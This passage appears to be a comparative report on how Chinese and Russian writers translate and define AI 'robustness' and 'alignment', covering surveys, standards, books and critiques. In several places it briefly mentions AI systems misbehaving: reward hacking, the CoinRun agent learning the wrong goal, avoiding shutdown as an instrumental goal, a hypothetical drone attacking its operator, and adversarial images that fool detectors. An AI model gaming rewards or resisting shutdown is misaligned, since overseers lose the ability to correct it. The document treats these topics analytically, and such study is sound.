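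They also argue from what criminals actually do. According to a study they cite, Apruzzese's "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", real attackers have little information about their target and use simple tricks. For instance, the makers of fake bank websites get past automatic detectors by distorting a logo or replacing a few letters. This is a good reason not to treat the mathematics as a description of crime, although attackers could change their habits.

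The three authors attribute the problem to a "misalignment" between how people and networks make decisions. This brings robustness close to alignment, and some Chinese researchers consider robustness a component of alignment. It also changes what counts as a solution, because the authors want networks that altered images would not fool, while a security team might be satisfied with a filter that blocks those images.

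If a rule required "protection against adversarial attacks", a company could comply under the narrow definition by training its model on altered images. The wide definition would also require it to check its training data, website and passwords.

### Security, quality or safety

Russian papers carry a library code that shows their field. The papers by Kotenko and colleagues and by Vorobyova both have codes under 004.056, the class for data security, and the journal printed the Kotenko paper under the heading "Information security". The standard GOST R 70462.1, by contrast, is classified under information technology in general. The international standards committee handles robustness in its working group on trustworthiness. The Russian counterpart to that group was to be a group on the "quality" of AI systems.

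In China, Jin and colleagues call weak robustness a serious 安全 hazard. The word can mean safety or security, but it most naturally means safety in their review, which covers factories, grids and vehicles. Two of the four authors work in civil engineering, and the review appeared in a special section on AI and engineering science in the journal of the country's main science foundation. TC260, a cybersecurity committee, also treats robustness as a matter of 安全. Its 2024 framework has separate entries for adversarial attacks and for weak robustness, which it attributes to changing environments as well as malicious interference.

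ISO/IEC list robustness as a separate property alongside safety, security, reliability and accuracy, which avoids having to class it under either safety or security. This is the most useful arrangement because a lack of robustness can lead to both accidental and deliberate harm. For example, a car could fail to detect the same pedestrian because of fog or because of a sticker placed by a criminal.

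The table compares the works by field and by the disturbances they cover.

| Work | Field | Disturbances covered |
|---|---|---|
| Kotenko and colleagues | Information security | Mainly deliberate attacks |
| Vorobyova | Information security | Deliberate attacks |
| GOST R 70462.1-2022 | Information technology | Any circumstances |
| GOST R 71738-2024 | Medicine | Varied data |
| Jin and colleagues | Engineering | Attacks and natural noise |

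### Changed conditions without an attacker

Robustness to an attacker and robustness to changed conditions need separate tests. The worked example shows that a model can withstand most random errors and still fail against a deliberate one of the same size. Conversely, a model that withstands every change up to ε may fail when a hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ by much more than ε.

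Several Russian researchers study robustness without assuming an attacker. *Robust Deep Learning* (Boldyrev, Shevelev and Ratnikov, 2025), a talk at a conference of Moscow's Higher School of Economics, lists situations that call for robust models, including faulty, noisy or incomplete data and systems that people find difficult to control. The list does not include attacks. *Формализация критериев оценки устойчивости обученных моделей к внешним воздействиям* (Melikhov, 2025), a paper from a conference on trusted AI, uses устойчивость for resistance to varied external influences and says that a system's reliability, безопасность and effectiveness depend on it.

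Pautov describes a way to measure this kind of robustness when the type of change is known, for example when a camera may be tilted. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and its next choice, "wolf", 0.3, a gap of 0.3. If the tilt changes every probability by less than half the gap, 0.15, "dog" remains the top answer. The method tests many random tilts to calculate an upper limit on how often a larger change would occur. The result is a probability that the network keeps its answer. This suits accidents better than attacks, because an attacker would look for the rare tilt that changes the answer.

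The reference list of GOST R 70462.1-2022 is fairly balanced, with 13 entries on camera sensors, blur and the distortion of images by moving air, and 17 on attacks through sound, such as voice commands that people cannot hear. The security papers are less balanced. Kotenko and colleagues mention that lightning, floods and animals cause faults in power grids, but focus on how attackers might mislead the AI that detects such faults. Their tables put "naturally perturbed data", which one study used to test a model, in the column for attacks. They also list real background noise as an attack when someone adds it to a recording on purpose. Their classification includes many ways to test a grid's AI against a hacker, but has no separate heading for tests against bad weather.

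## Alignment in Chinese

The Chinese word for "alignment" is 对齐 (*duiqi*), literally "lining up". Office workers used it long before AI researchers did. In a word processor, 左对齐 means "align left". In Chinese technology companies, to 对齐 with colleagues means making sure everyone has the same goal or plan. Critics of company jargon mock the phrase 对齐颗粒度 ("align the granularity"), which means agreeing on how much detail to go into. English "align" has the same two uses, so the translation fits closely. Neither use concerns morality, and the word alone doesn't specify what an AI system should line up with.

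### How 对齐 became the standard word

Chinese translators took time to settle on 对齐. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the Asilomar AI principles, one of which is headed "Value Alignment". A widely copied Chinese version translates this as 价值归属, roughly "where values belong". Book titles changed in a similar way over time. After Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Chinese publishers brought out *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *The Alignment Problem* (2020), by the writer Brian Christian.

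| Author | English title | Chinese title | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies | 超级智能：路线图、危险性与应对策略 (2015) | Superintelligence: Roadmap, Dangers and Countermeasures |
| Russell | Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control | AI新生：破解人机共存密码 (2020) | AI's New Life: Cracking the Code of Human–Machine Coexistence |
| Christian | The Alignment Problem: Machine Learning and Human Values | 人机对齐：如何让人工智能学习人类价值观 (2023) | Human–Machine Alignment: How to Get AI to Learn Human Values |

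Bostrom wrote mainly about a "control problem" and about "loading" values into a machine, so the 2015 translation had little need for a word for alignment. The Chinese title of Russell's book replaces "control" with "coexistence". The Chinese title of Christian's book uses 对齐 but drops "problem", and its subtitle refers to AI learning human values. Publishers choose titles to sell books, so these titles are weak evidence of what the translators thought, but they suggest that by 2023 a publisher expected ordinary readers to accept 对齐.

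Researchers were also using 对齐 by August 2023, when Xiong (2023) presented *大语言模型对齐*, a survey of language model alignment, at China's national conference on computational linguistics. The term was probably an easy choice for that audience, who already used 词对齐 ("word alignment") for matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation.

### Intentions and values

English-speaking writers use "alignment" to mean either that an AI system does what its operator intends or that it acts on good values. These two senses conflict when the operator has bad intentions. For example, a chatbot that refuses to help a fraudster impersonate a bank is acting on a value its operator doesn't share, so it is aligned only in the second sense.

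Chinese writers have several compounds, and some point more clearly to one sense than others.

| Chinese term | Literal meaning | Sense it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 对齐 | Lining up | Either, until the writer adds an object |
| 价值对齐 | Value alignment | Acting on good values |
| 超级对齐 | Superalignment | Either, for AI more capable than its overseers |
| 安全对齐 | Safety alignment | Refusing harmful requests |
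| 对齐技术 | Alignment techniques | Either, and sometimes neither |

价值对齐 (value alignment) has the strongest moral connotations. Xiong pairs capability with 智 ("intelligence") and value alignment with 善 ("goodness"), and argues that AI needs both. The argument starts from two ideas familiar from Bostrom: a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so greater intelligence does not automatically make it kinder, and very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Xiong concludes that developers have to add goodness deliberately, and that research on goodness has fallen behind research on capability.

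超级对齐 (superalignment) translates the name of a project that OpenAI launched in July 2023. The project studied how to ensure that AI much smarter than people would "follow human intent". Chinese researchers have taken up its methods. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes a paper from Alibaba's DAMO Academy in which two strong models debate each other. A weaker model learns from the debate to judge answers better, then supervises the training of a stronger one. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu had people judge critiques of an AI's answers, and critiques of those critiques. People often judged the critiques more easily and accurately than the answers themselves, but current models were poor at critiquing their own work this way.

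The phrase 对齐技术 ("alignment techniques") can mean almost unrelated things. Huang Xuanjing's slides *大语言模型对齐技术*, from Fudan University, explain why models need alignment by showing harmful answers and questions designed to provoke them. The examples include a model's list of ways to commit suicide and a question about which ethnic minority a school bully most likely belongs to. But *面向自动驾驶的大模型对齐技术* (Tang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same phrase for fitting a general model to driving, through extra training or carefully written prompts. Its abstract doesn't mention values. A search for Chinese papers on 对齐 would therefore return some that English-speaking researchers would call domain adaptation.

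### The Peking University survey

The most detailed account of alignment by a Chinese group is the English-language survey *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). It defines the aim as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, which includes both English senses. Most of its authors work at Peking University, but others are at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California, so the survey is not evidence of a purely Chinese view. *对齐的理论、技术与评估* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is a shorter Chinese version with four authors.

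Both versions name four principles, known by the English initials RICE:

- Robustness (鲁棒性): the system works reliably in varied conditions and under attack.
- Interpretability (可解释性): people can understand how it reaches decisions, and it does not hide its reasoning.
- Controllability (可控性): people can direct it, correct it and shut it down.
- Ethicality (道德性): it keeps to moral standards and social norms.

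The authors call these intermediate objectives that serve alignment, not ends in themselves. The survey then divides the work into a cycle with four parts:

1. *Learning from feedback.* In the usual method for chatbots, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training steers the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly.
2. *Learning under distribution shift.* Developers try to make sure that good behaviour in training continues in new conditions. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an AI player to collect a coin. When they moved the coin, the player often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still play well, but it had learned the wrong goal.
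3. *Assurance.* Testers look for evidence that the system is aligned, through safety evaluations, red-teaming and study of its inner workings.
4. *Governance.* Governments, companies and outside auditors make rules for how people build and use it.

"Forward alignment" (前向对齐) consists of learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift, and produces a trained system. "Backward alignment" (后向对齐) consists of assurance and governance, which check the system and set requirements for the next round of training. These checks and rules also apply before and during training, so "backward" doesn't mean "afterwards".

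Many English-language writers define alignment more narrowly. They divide it into "outer alignment", giving the system the right goal, and "inner alignment", ensuring that the system learns that goal. Ji and colleagues match these roughly to learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift, and add that assurance and governance go beyond both. They count company audits and international agreements on AI as part of alignment. They also include adversarial training, which exposes a model to altered inputs until those inputs no longer cause errors. An English-speaking specialist might classify the agreements as policy and adversarial training as security.

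The wide definition is useful in practice because a well-trained model can still cause harm if nobody checks it. But it also makes the word less informative, since a company could say it works on alignment when it only audits its products and has no way to find out what goals they have learned. The survey does partly separate alignment from AI safety as a whole. It places malicious use and races between developers at the edge of alignment, though it notes that the boundary is becoming blurred.

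This scope, which did not come from the Chinese language, has spread in English. IBM's *What is AI alignment?*, a guide for general readers, lists controllability and ethicality among its principles. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), a philosophical paper, presents forward and backward alignment next to inner and outer alignment as alternative frameworks.

Not all Chinese researchers use "alignment" as broadly as Ji and colleagues, for whom it covers nearly the whole field. Zhou Bowen and colleagues at Shanghai AI Lab rank safety methods in levels and call the lowest "approximate alignment". It contains basic methods such as training a model on good examples or making it forget dangerous material. Learning from human feedback, which Ji and colleagues treat as a typical alignment method, is one level up. At the top level, a model reflects on its own understanding of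 human values. Logogram doubts that this order makes sense, because making a model forget something often involves much the same kind of training as learning from feedback.

### The survey's wording in English and Chinese

A few phrases differ between the two versions of the survey, but the main definitions are the same, so a Chinese reader would learn the English meaning of alignment from it.

| English version | Chinese version | Literal meaning of the Chinese |
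|---|---|---|
| Behave "in line with" human intentions and values | 与……相一致 | Be consistent with |
| Misalignment | 对齐失败 | Failure of alignment |
| Assurance | 对齐保证 | Alignment assurance, or guarantee |
| Malicious use "might not be considered a failure of alignment" | 不应被视为对齐失败 | Should not be regarded as a failure of alignment |
| AI that is "aligned with the public interest" | 符合公众利益 | In accordance with the public interest |

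The sentence on malicious use changes most. The English version says that one might not count malicious use as a failure of alignment, because a system that helps a criminal is aligned with its user. The Chinese version says that one should not. This stronger wording makes a tension in the survey more obvious, because a model that helps a terrorist does what its user intended but fails ethicality, one of the survey's four principles of alignment. The English version resolves this a few paragraphs later by describing such a model as aligned with an individual but not with universally held human values.

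English speakers can use "aligned" both for a technical result and for any policy that agrees with something. The Chinese version keeps 对齐 for the technical result and uses the ordinary verb 符合 ("accord with") in the policy phrase about the public interest. Searching a Chinese text for 对齐 will miss sentences like this one, and translating 符合 as "aligned" may make an ordinary policy statement sound technical.

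对齐保证 could also mislead, because 保证 often means "guarantee", but the survey warns that assurance alone cannot give full confidence. Engineers are less likely to misread it, since they know the word from 质量保证 ("quality assurance"). Zhao uses 保障 for "assurance". "Misalignment" also has more than one translation, and other Chinese texts use 失配.

The Chinese version doesn't play down extreme risks. Its abstract cites the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction, which the February 2024 English version cites in its introduction instead. The Chinese abstract probably differs because the text follows an earlier English draft, not because it was meant to alarm Chinese readers.

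### Zeng Yi's proposal for mutual adaptation

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences accepts the term "superalignment" but wants to change its meaning. A World Internet Conference report on global AI governance, which Zeng co-led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, lists the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment in its writing group. In *Redefining Superalignment* (2025), Zeng and colleagues argue that existing methods impose human values on AI in one direction only, and that this will not work for a superintelligent system with a will of its own. They propose "super co-alignment", in which people and AI jointly shape the values of a shared society.

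The proposal has two parts. People oversee the system from outside and make the final decisions, with help from automated checks. The system also develops self-awareness, self-reflection and empathy, so that it works out what people want and puts their well-being first without being told to. This resembles the office sense of 对齐, in which colleagues come to agree, more than the typesetting sense, in which text moves to a fixed line.

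The two parts of the plan could conflict. If people always make the final decision, AI can only advise on shaping values. Otherwise, a system that argues better than people do could persuade them to accept values that suit it. The plan also depends on distinguishing a system that has empathy from one that only imitates it, and researchers have no accepted test for that.

Other Chinese scientists disagree about whether alignment needs anything like a mind. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua has speculated that fully aligning a language model with people would require self-awareness, but considers this unnecessary because machine intelligence need not match human intelligence. Zhang also argues that an intelligent machine needs some freedom and cannot obey people completely. In their 2021 paper, Huang Tiejun and co-authors suggested giving AI human values through programs that imitate evolution, but called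 this extremely difficult and concluded that only a full simulation of the human brain would achieve it.

Mutual adaptation also appears in research outside China. In 2024, Hua Shen and colleagues, many of them at American universities, reviewed similar work under the name "bidirectional human-AI alignment". Their framework covers both aligning AI with humans and aligning humans with AI. Zeng applies a similar idea to a future superintelligence.

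### Value alignment as a "pseudo-concept"

Wang Huanchao is a senior researcher at the Tencent Research Institute, part of one of China's largest AI developers. In a 2026 essay, Wang rejects value alignment as a "pseudo-concept" that rests on three false assumptions: that people can define values, that humanity is a single subject, and that influence runs only from people to AI. Wang concludes that much alignment work is "alignment theatre", which calms the public and investors but doesn't reduce risk.

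The essay opens with OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of its computing power and four years, but closed it after ten months. Wang takes the closure as a sign that engineering may never solve the problem. But a company can close a team for many reasons, and this team was studying whether AI would follow human intentions, which is a different problem from defining human values.

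Wang's discussion of how to define values relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that ultimate values such as liberty, equality and security conflict and have no common measure. Ji and colleagues also accept that values differ greatly between cultures, but they cite a survey of 20 countries by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that identified ten values people recognise everywhere. Berlin's view rules out a single scale for ranking all values, but people can still agree on limits, for instance that a chatbot should not help anyone make a nerve agent. His view also has little bearing on aligning AI with human intentions, since we can see that the CoinRun player learned the wrong goal without a theory of justice.

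Wang adds that a team at Berkeley found 67 principles in conflict with one another in the "constitution" published by the AI company Anthropic, and that the document had no way to resolve these conflicts. This criticism is out of date, because *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced the list of principles with explanations and an order of priority for conflicts.

Wang also cites research by Stanford and MIT in which alignment training made models 8.3 to 14.7 percent worse at certain difficult tasks. The essay gives no authors or titles, so the research is hard to check. Even if the figures are right, they show that alignment training has a drawback, not that the concept is empty. Zilan Qian, who published an English translation of the essay, is unsure about this argument and suggests that it may reflect a Chinese concern, because Chinese laboratories have less computing power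 to spare.

Wang is more persuasive on who speaks for humanity. The essay describes a few private companies on the American West Coast as "ghostwriters" who draft values for everyone else. Qian strongly agrees that humanity is not a single subject. But Wang goes too far in claiming that technical writers almost never discuss the problem. Ji and colleagues point out that "human" can mean anyone from one person to the whole species, that feedback from some groups may be missing, and that voting methods could combine people's preferences more fairly. Still, discussing the problem in a survey paper gives the public no say, so Wang's complaint about power remains.

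The same complaint applies in China, where companies and regulators also choose values for users, but the essay doesn't mention this. It may have been written with only American companies in mind, or it may have avoided a politically sensitive subject.

Wang's evidence that AI also influences people includes an MIT study of 4,200 long-term AI users. According to Wang, over 18 months their ideas of good writing became more alike and closer to the AI's style. Ji and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which recommendation systems change what people like, and treat it as a fault that alignment should prevent. They also cite the view that AI should not lock in present values. Wang is therefore right that AI changes people, but wrong to suppose that alignment researchers must assume that it doesn't.

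Wang proposes replacing alignment with "deliberation", in which everyone affected keeps discussing what AI should do. Companies would disclose who wrote their alignment documents and how much they spend on the work, and sociologists and educators would lead research into how AI changes people. Wang would also remove terms such as "superintelligence" from public debate and focus on problems people can already observe. Qian objects that policy takes time and must also prepare for future capabilities, and that the essay is too harsh on researchers who do important work. One reader of the translation replied that Wang has legitimate frustrations but no better solution. Deliberation would also leave part of the alignment problem unsolved, because engineers would still have to make the model do what the public had decided.

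### "Whose values" in official documents

Chinese officials have begun to use alignment terms, mostly in plans and commentary. In January 2025 TC260 published a draft map of 24 current and future standards. According to Concordia AI, the map includes a planned standard on "safety alignment", separate from one on loss of control. A researcher at a government centre for testing information security singled out provisions on "value alignment" in TC260's 2024 framework. But alignment was not among the six priorities that TC260 announced in April 2026.

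The binding rules settle whose values count without using the word "alignment". The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold the "socialist core values" (社会主义核心价值观). The official list has twelve, including prosperity, democracy, harmony, freedom, equality and patriotism. These values could conflict in the way Berlin described, since a frank answer about a protest might serve freedom but disturb harmony. In practice, regulators avoid the conflict by judging chatbots against the national standard's list of forbidden outputs.

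In international documents, the Chinese government gives a different answer. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 lists the common values of humanity as peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. The official English version calls on countries to "align" AI development with these values, but the Chinese verb is 符合 ("accord with"), as in the survey's sentence on the public interest. English readers may therefore mistake a diplomatic statement of principle for a commitment to alignment research. The document also says the purpose of AI is 智能向善 ("intelligence for good"), which combines intelligence and goodness as Xiong does.

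Researchers have more freedom to choose which values to align models with. Ji and colleagues' definition of ethicality refers to "global moral standards" and the values of human society, but not to the socialist core values. Huang Xuanjing's slides refer to FLAMES, a Chinese-language test of value alignment whose morality section includes traditional values such as harmony. A model that does well on FLAMES could still fail the regulator's test if it criticised one-party rule.

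## Alignment in Russian

Russian writers have not settled on one word for "alignment". They use выравнивание (*vyravnivanie*, "levelling" or "lining up"), согласование (*soglasovanie*, "bringing into agreement") and the loanword элайнмент, which copies the English sound. Many leave the word in English.

### What the words suggest

According to LessWrong's *AI alignment* (2025), the English term was meant to suggest pointing an AI in a direction, as engineers have to point a rocket after building it. Neither of the two native Russian words suggests this.

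Выравнивание comes from ровный, "even" or "flat", and people use it for levelling ground or lining up text. The online dictionary WikDict translates "alignment" as выравнивание in the sense of arranging things in a line, and as регулировка in the sense of adjusting the parts of a mechanism, which is closer to what engineers do to a model. Согласование comes from the word for agreement. In grammar, it means matching an adjective to its noun, and in Russian offices it means getting other departments to approve a document. It suggests two sides that each have a say, like the office sense of the Chinese 对齐.

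*Некоторые вопросы перевода научных исследований по экономике искусственного интеллекта* (Makedonsky, 2026), a conference paper from a St Petersburg engineering university, calls both native words traditional but finds выравнивание "semantically deficient" because it hides what economists call the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a homeowner, hires an agent, such as a builder, who knows more about the work and may cut corners. Similarly, people give an AI system a task but cannot see how it will reach the goal. Makedonsky therefore proposes целевое согласование ("goal alignment") or согласование стимулов ("alignment of incentives"). For "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted, the paper proposes "opportunistic behaviour of the algorithm".

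"Goal alignment" is the better of the two proposals because it specifies what has to match. "Alignment of incentives" fits a builder, who already has interests and responds to payment, but training can change an AI system's goals. "Opportunistic" also implies that the system knows it is cheating, which reward hacking doesn't require.

Even a single article may use several translations. The Moscow sociologist Deviatko (2023) uses ориентация ("orientation") in the title of *Проблема ориентации искусственного интеллекта на человеческие ценности (AI value alignment)* and совмещение in the keywords. Совмещение means making two things coincide, as when chip makers position one layer over another. The text also uses гармонизация ("harmonisation") and, in quotation marks, выравнивание. Of these words, ориентация comes closest to the image of the rocket, but Deviatko still adds the English term in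 brackets to show which debate the article belongs to.

### Companies and philosophers

Russian companies mostly keep the English word "alignment" and use it for a stage of product development. T-Bank, a large Russian bank with its own AI laboratory, released a free library of tools called Turbo Alignment to help other companies build products on language models (T-Bank, 2024). A later Russian press release gives the name of the laboratory's "AI Alignment" research group in English, but describes the group's new method as a way of "adapting" language models (T-Bank, 2025). The method reduces over-optimisation, in which a model trained for a narrow task relies too heavily on chance errors and produces strange text. Alignment researchers elsewhere study the same fault, because a model that exploits errors in its training signal isn't doing what its trainers wanted. The bank announced that the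 method improved the security and accuracy of AI responses by up to 15 percent.

In a 2025 report on a model from Yandex, Russia's largest search company, the technology site d-economy.ru translates "alignment" as выравнивание. It describes this as an extra stage of tuning, after which the model could carry out tasks that users described in a prompt. Yandex also released a version without this stage. A reader would conclude that an unaligned model follows instructions poorly, not that it might be dangerous.

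Some researchers do alignment work without using any word for alignment. Kosenko, Kuratov and Zharikova (2023) trained models to follow instructions in Russian. Their paper, *Большие языковые модели для следования инструкциям на русском языке*, calls this process дообучение ("further training").

In philosophy, выравнивание refers to a much larger problem. In *Метаэтические основания выравнивания искусственного интеллекта*, Snetkov (2025) uses проблема выравнивания ("the alignment problem") so often that he abbreviates it to ПВ. He defines it as the need to build moral values into AI systems to minimise existential risks, and asks which values these should be rather than how to engineer them.

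Snetkov argues that giving AI no values would not solve the problem, because choosing neutrality is itself a moral choice. This is correct, but it does not show what developers should choose, only that they cannot avoid responsibility. Snetkov argues less convincingly that a "strong" AI would have moral values, because it could set its own final goals and final goals rest on moral values. But Snetkov also describes Bostrom's imaginary AI, which destroys humanity to make paperclips and has a final goal that rests on no moral value.

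Snetkov's most original idea is a "metaproblem of alignment", which is that people may want machines to follow different moral rules from humans. The evidence is a survey by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues about sacrificing one person to save four. Snetkov reports that about half the respondents rejected the sacrifice when a human made the decision, and that only 13 percent accepted it from a machine. The result for machines is backwards, because Malle and colleagues found that people were more willing to accept the sacrifice from a robot than from a human. This mistake does not undermine the idea, which requires only that the two standards differ. If they do, a developer who copies human behaviour perfectly could still build a machine that people consider immoral.

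The English term also appears in university ethics. Muminova (2024), a master's student at Moscow State University, gave a conference talk whose title begins in English, *The Alignment Problem*, and continues in Russian ("values and artificial intelligence").

| Year | Work | Setting | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Deviatko | Sociology journal | Ориентация, совмещение | Choosing moral values for AI |
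| 2023 | Kosenko and colleagues | Mathematics and computing journal | Дообучение | Teaching a model to follow instructions |
| 2024 | Muminova | Student ethics conference | English | Values and AI |
| 2024–25 | T-Bank | Company press releases | English | Adapting a model to a task |
| 2025 | d-economy.ru | Technology news | English, with выравнивание as a gloss | A stage of tuning |
| 2025 | Snetkov | Philosophy journal | Выравнивание | Moral values and existential risk |
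| 2026 | Makedonsky | Conference paper on translation | Целевое согласование (proposed) | Goals of principal and agent |

These examples are too few to establish how common each word is in Russian, but they show that the same word can mean different things in different settings. An engineer who writes выравнивание may mean getting a chatbot to answer the question, while a philosopher may mean getting a superintelligence to spare humanity. The English word "alignment" is also used both for following intentions and for acting on good values, but English-speaking researchers have more surveys and textbooks that explain how the two are connected.

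### Books and volunteers

The first Russian books on the subject had no word for alignment in their titles. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became *Искусственный интеллект. Этапы. Угрозы. Стратегии* (2016), "Artificial Intelligence: Stages, Threats, Strategies", which drops the idea of superintelligence. Russell's *Human Compatible* became *Совместимость. Как контролировать искусственный интеллект* (2021), "Compatibility: How to Control Artificial Intelligence". This title keeps "control", which the Chinese title had replaced with "coexistence", and makes the book sound like a manual. The English term was fairly new too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, trace "the alignment problem" to a paper they wrote with others in 2014, the year Bostrom's book came out in English.

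Volunteers translated more of the technical debate. Their site, lesswrong.ru, has a Russian version of a long overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, titled *Обзор катастрофических рисков ИИ*. The 147 works in its list of sources remain in English, so a Russian reader who wants to check a claim or read further soon has to read English. Readers are asked to rate the quality of each translation, a useful check on work that no publisher has edited, but nobody had yet rated the page of sources.

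A 2018 interview shows what such readers were discussing before chatbots became popular. It took place at a LessWrong meetup at ITMO University in St Petersburg. The interviewer belonged to the Russian effective altruism society, part of a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good. The interviewee was a software developer about to attend a summer school on "human-aligned AI" in Prague. The interviewer said that someone might design an AI to be destructive, or that an AI with a good purpose might choose a destructive way to achieve it. The second danger is an alignment problem, although neither of them called it that.

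The developer thought that trying to guess the plans of a strong AI was as pointless as a worm trying to understand human thoughts, and worried more that states, religions and businesses would use weak AI to gain power. Asked about Bostrom's book, the developer replied, "I hardly read any fiction." The published text is an automatic English translation of the recording, so it is better evidence of the ideas being discussed than of the Russian words used for them.

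More recent discussion takes place on public Telegram channels. One post from late 2024 explains "the hard bits", Soares's name for the fundamental problems that, in his view, most safety researchers avoid in favour of easier ones. The original hard bit was the "sharp left turn", a sudden and very large increase in how widely an AI can apply its abilities, after which existing safety methods might stop working. The post explains both ideas in Russian but leaves their names in English. It translates "prosaic", the English jargon for research on current kinds of AI, literally as прозаичный, which in ordinary Russian means "humdrum" and makes the research sound duller than the English term does.

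The same channel writes "safety" in Cyrillic as сейфти (*seyfti*) and uses it for the research field. Nobody would take сейфти to mean protection against hackers, which безопасность can also mean, but the loanword makes sense only to people who already know the field. The channel also directs readers to international programmes that operate in English, such as AI Safety Camp, where its own team was running a project. A Russian speaker who becomes seriously interested in alignment therefore has little reason to develop a Russian vocabulary for it.

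### Deviatko's sociological argument

Deviatko argues that engineers cannot solve value alignment without sociologists and social psychologists who study morality. Mid-twentieth-century writers imagined robots controlled by built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws, but Deviatko says AI now works too fast for people to supervise each action directly. It therefore needs some way to judge what is harmful, and people's judgements of harm depend on who is judging, what the person who acted intended and how far that person could control the result.

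Deviatko uses Stanisław Lem's novel *Осмотр на месте* (1982) to show what happens when engineers ignore this. In the novel, tiny machines fill the environment and physically stop people from hurting each other. The citizens are safe but have lost much of their freedom, and they cannot argue with the machines.

Deviatko then rejects two technical shortcuts. One is to collect people's moral judgements and train AI on them. In a study on car accidents, Franklin and colleagues found that people consistently blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers in the same situation. A manufacturer can learn from this that people judge machines more severely, but not how the car should behave.

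The other shortcut is to let a language model make the moral judgement. In December 2022 Deviatko told ChatGPT that most people would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, and asked it to explain why they were wrong. ChatGPT defended the majority and ended with remarks about personal values. Deviatko concludes that such models, at least with their present architecture, cannot depart from the dominant view in their training data and so cannot weigh opposing arguments. That conclusion was too strong for a test of one early chatbot, and later models can readily produce arguments against diverting the trolley. But producing arguments for both sides doesn't by itself make a model a good judge, so Deviatko's wider doubt about delegating moral decisions remains reasonable.

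The constructive part starts from a 2020 paper by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. Gabriel separates the technical problem of giving AI values from the normative problem of choosing them. He proposes choosing them fairly with John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people pick rules for society without knowing what their position in it will be. Gabriel and colleagues later tested this in a laboratory game. Players who did not know their position tended to want an AI assistant to help the worst-off player.

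Deviatko considers this a step in the right direction but suggests a different experiment. Participants would act as outside arbiters with no stake in the result, and would rank the principles an AI should apply across many similar cases. Researchers could also vary the setting, because people's ideas of fairness change with the institution and with what is being shared out. For a list of values to start from, Deviatko prefers a theory that finds seven moral rules in many cultures:

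- help your relatives
- be loyal to your group
- return favours
- be brave
- respect authority
- divide disputed resources fairly
- respect property

Deviatko's experiment would offer a practical way to find out what ordinary people consider fair, which the technical literature often lacks. It also avoids a weakness of the veil of ignorance, since real people who imagine themselves behind the veil still calculate their chances. But the arbiters' answers would show only what people believe to be right. If most arbiters ranked respect for authority above an individual's rights, their answers would not show whether an AI should act on that preference. Deviatko insists elsewhere in the article that basic rights need protection, so the experiment would need limits set by some other means.

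The article also barely addresses whether a system will learn the values people choose. Its main example of a system that works around its instructions is a US Air Force drone that supposedly attacked its own operator in a simulation to score more points. The colonel who told the story soon explained that it was a thought experiment and that no such simulation had been run. The article could have used a real case instead, such as the CoinRun player that ran past the coin.

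### Sokolova on scientists and corporations

In the 2025 article *Scientists for the Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, Sokolova presents AI safety as a conflict between technology corporations and well-known researchers, above all the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. In this account, the researchers have to oppose the corporations' interests to warn the public about uncontrolled competition between companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Sokolova thus treats safety as a question of who has power over the technology, whereas Deviatko and Snetkov ask which values it should have.

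The division between scientists and corporations is less clear than Sokolova's article suggests. Sokolova includes the entrepreneur Elon Musk among those who give warnings, and Yann LeCun, a scientist of similar standing to Hinton, among Hinton's opponents. The article's sources are largely American newspapers, laws and open letters. Sokolova works at the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for the study of the United States and Canada, so this is not necessarily a sign that Russians see AI safety as a foreign quarrel.

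### Why alignment has a small place in Russian programmes

Alignment has rarely featured in the official Russian vocabulary, where the main term is "trusted AI". Chesalov, Vlaskin and Bakanach (2022), who helped to write the programme of an AI centre at a Moscow technical university, published a glossary of more than 1,000 terms. It has no entry for "AI alignment", though it has entries for "AI accelerator", "AI benchmark" and "AI camera". They recall heated arguments over how to translate the "general" in "artificial general intelligence" and how to define trusted AI.

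Searching official documents and conference programmes for согласование or выравнивание is a poor way to find Russian work on alignment. Согласование appears wherever one ministry has to approve another's draft, and выравнивание is the standard term for grants that even out the budgets of rich and poor regions. A search could therefore return texts unrelated to alignment and miss a relevant paper on дообучение. English keywords can be more useful. A 2025 paper in the journal of ISP RAS, on protecting language models from users who try to extract forbidden information, has both "alignment" and "trustworthy artificial intelligence" among its keywords. The term has thus reached the centre of Russian work on trusted AI, at least in its English keywords.

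Four explanations for the small place of alignment are plausible, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Training models to follow instructions goes by other names in Russian, as Kosenko and colleagues and T-Bank show. The difference in names doesn't account for research on whether a model has learned a goal that its developers did not intend, which neither source describes.

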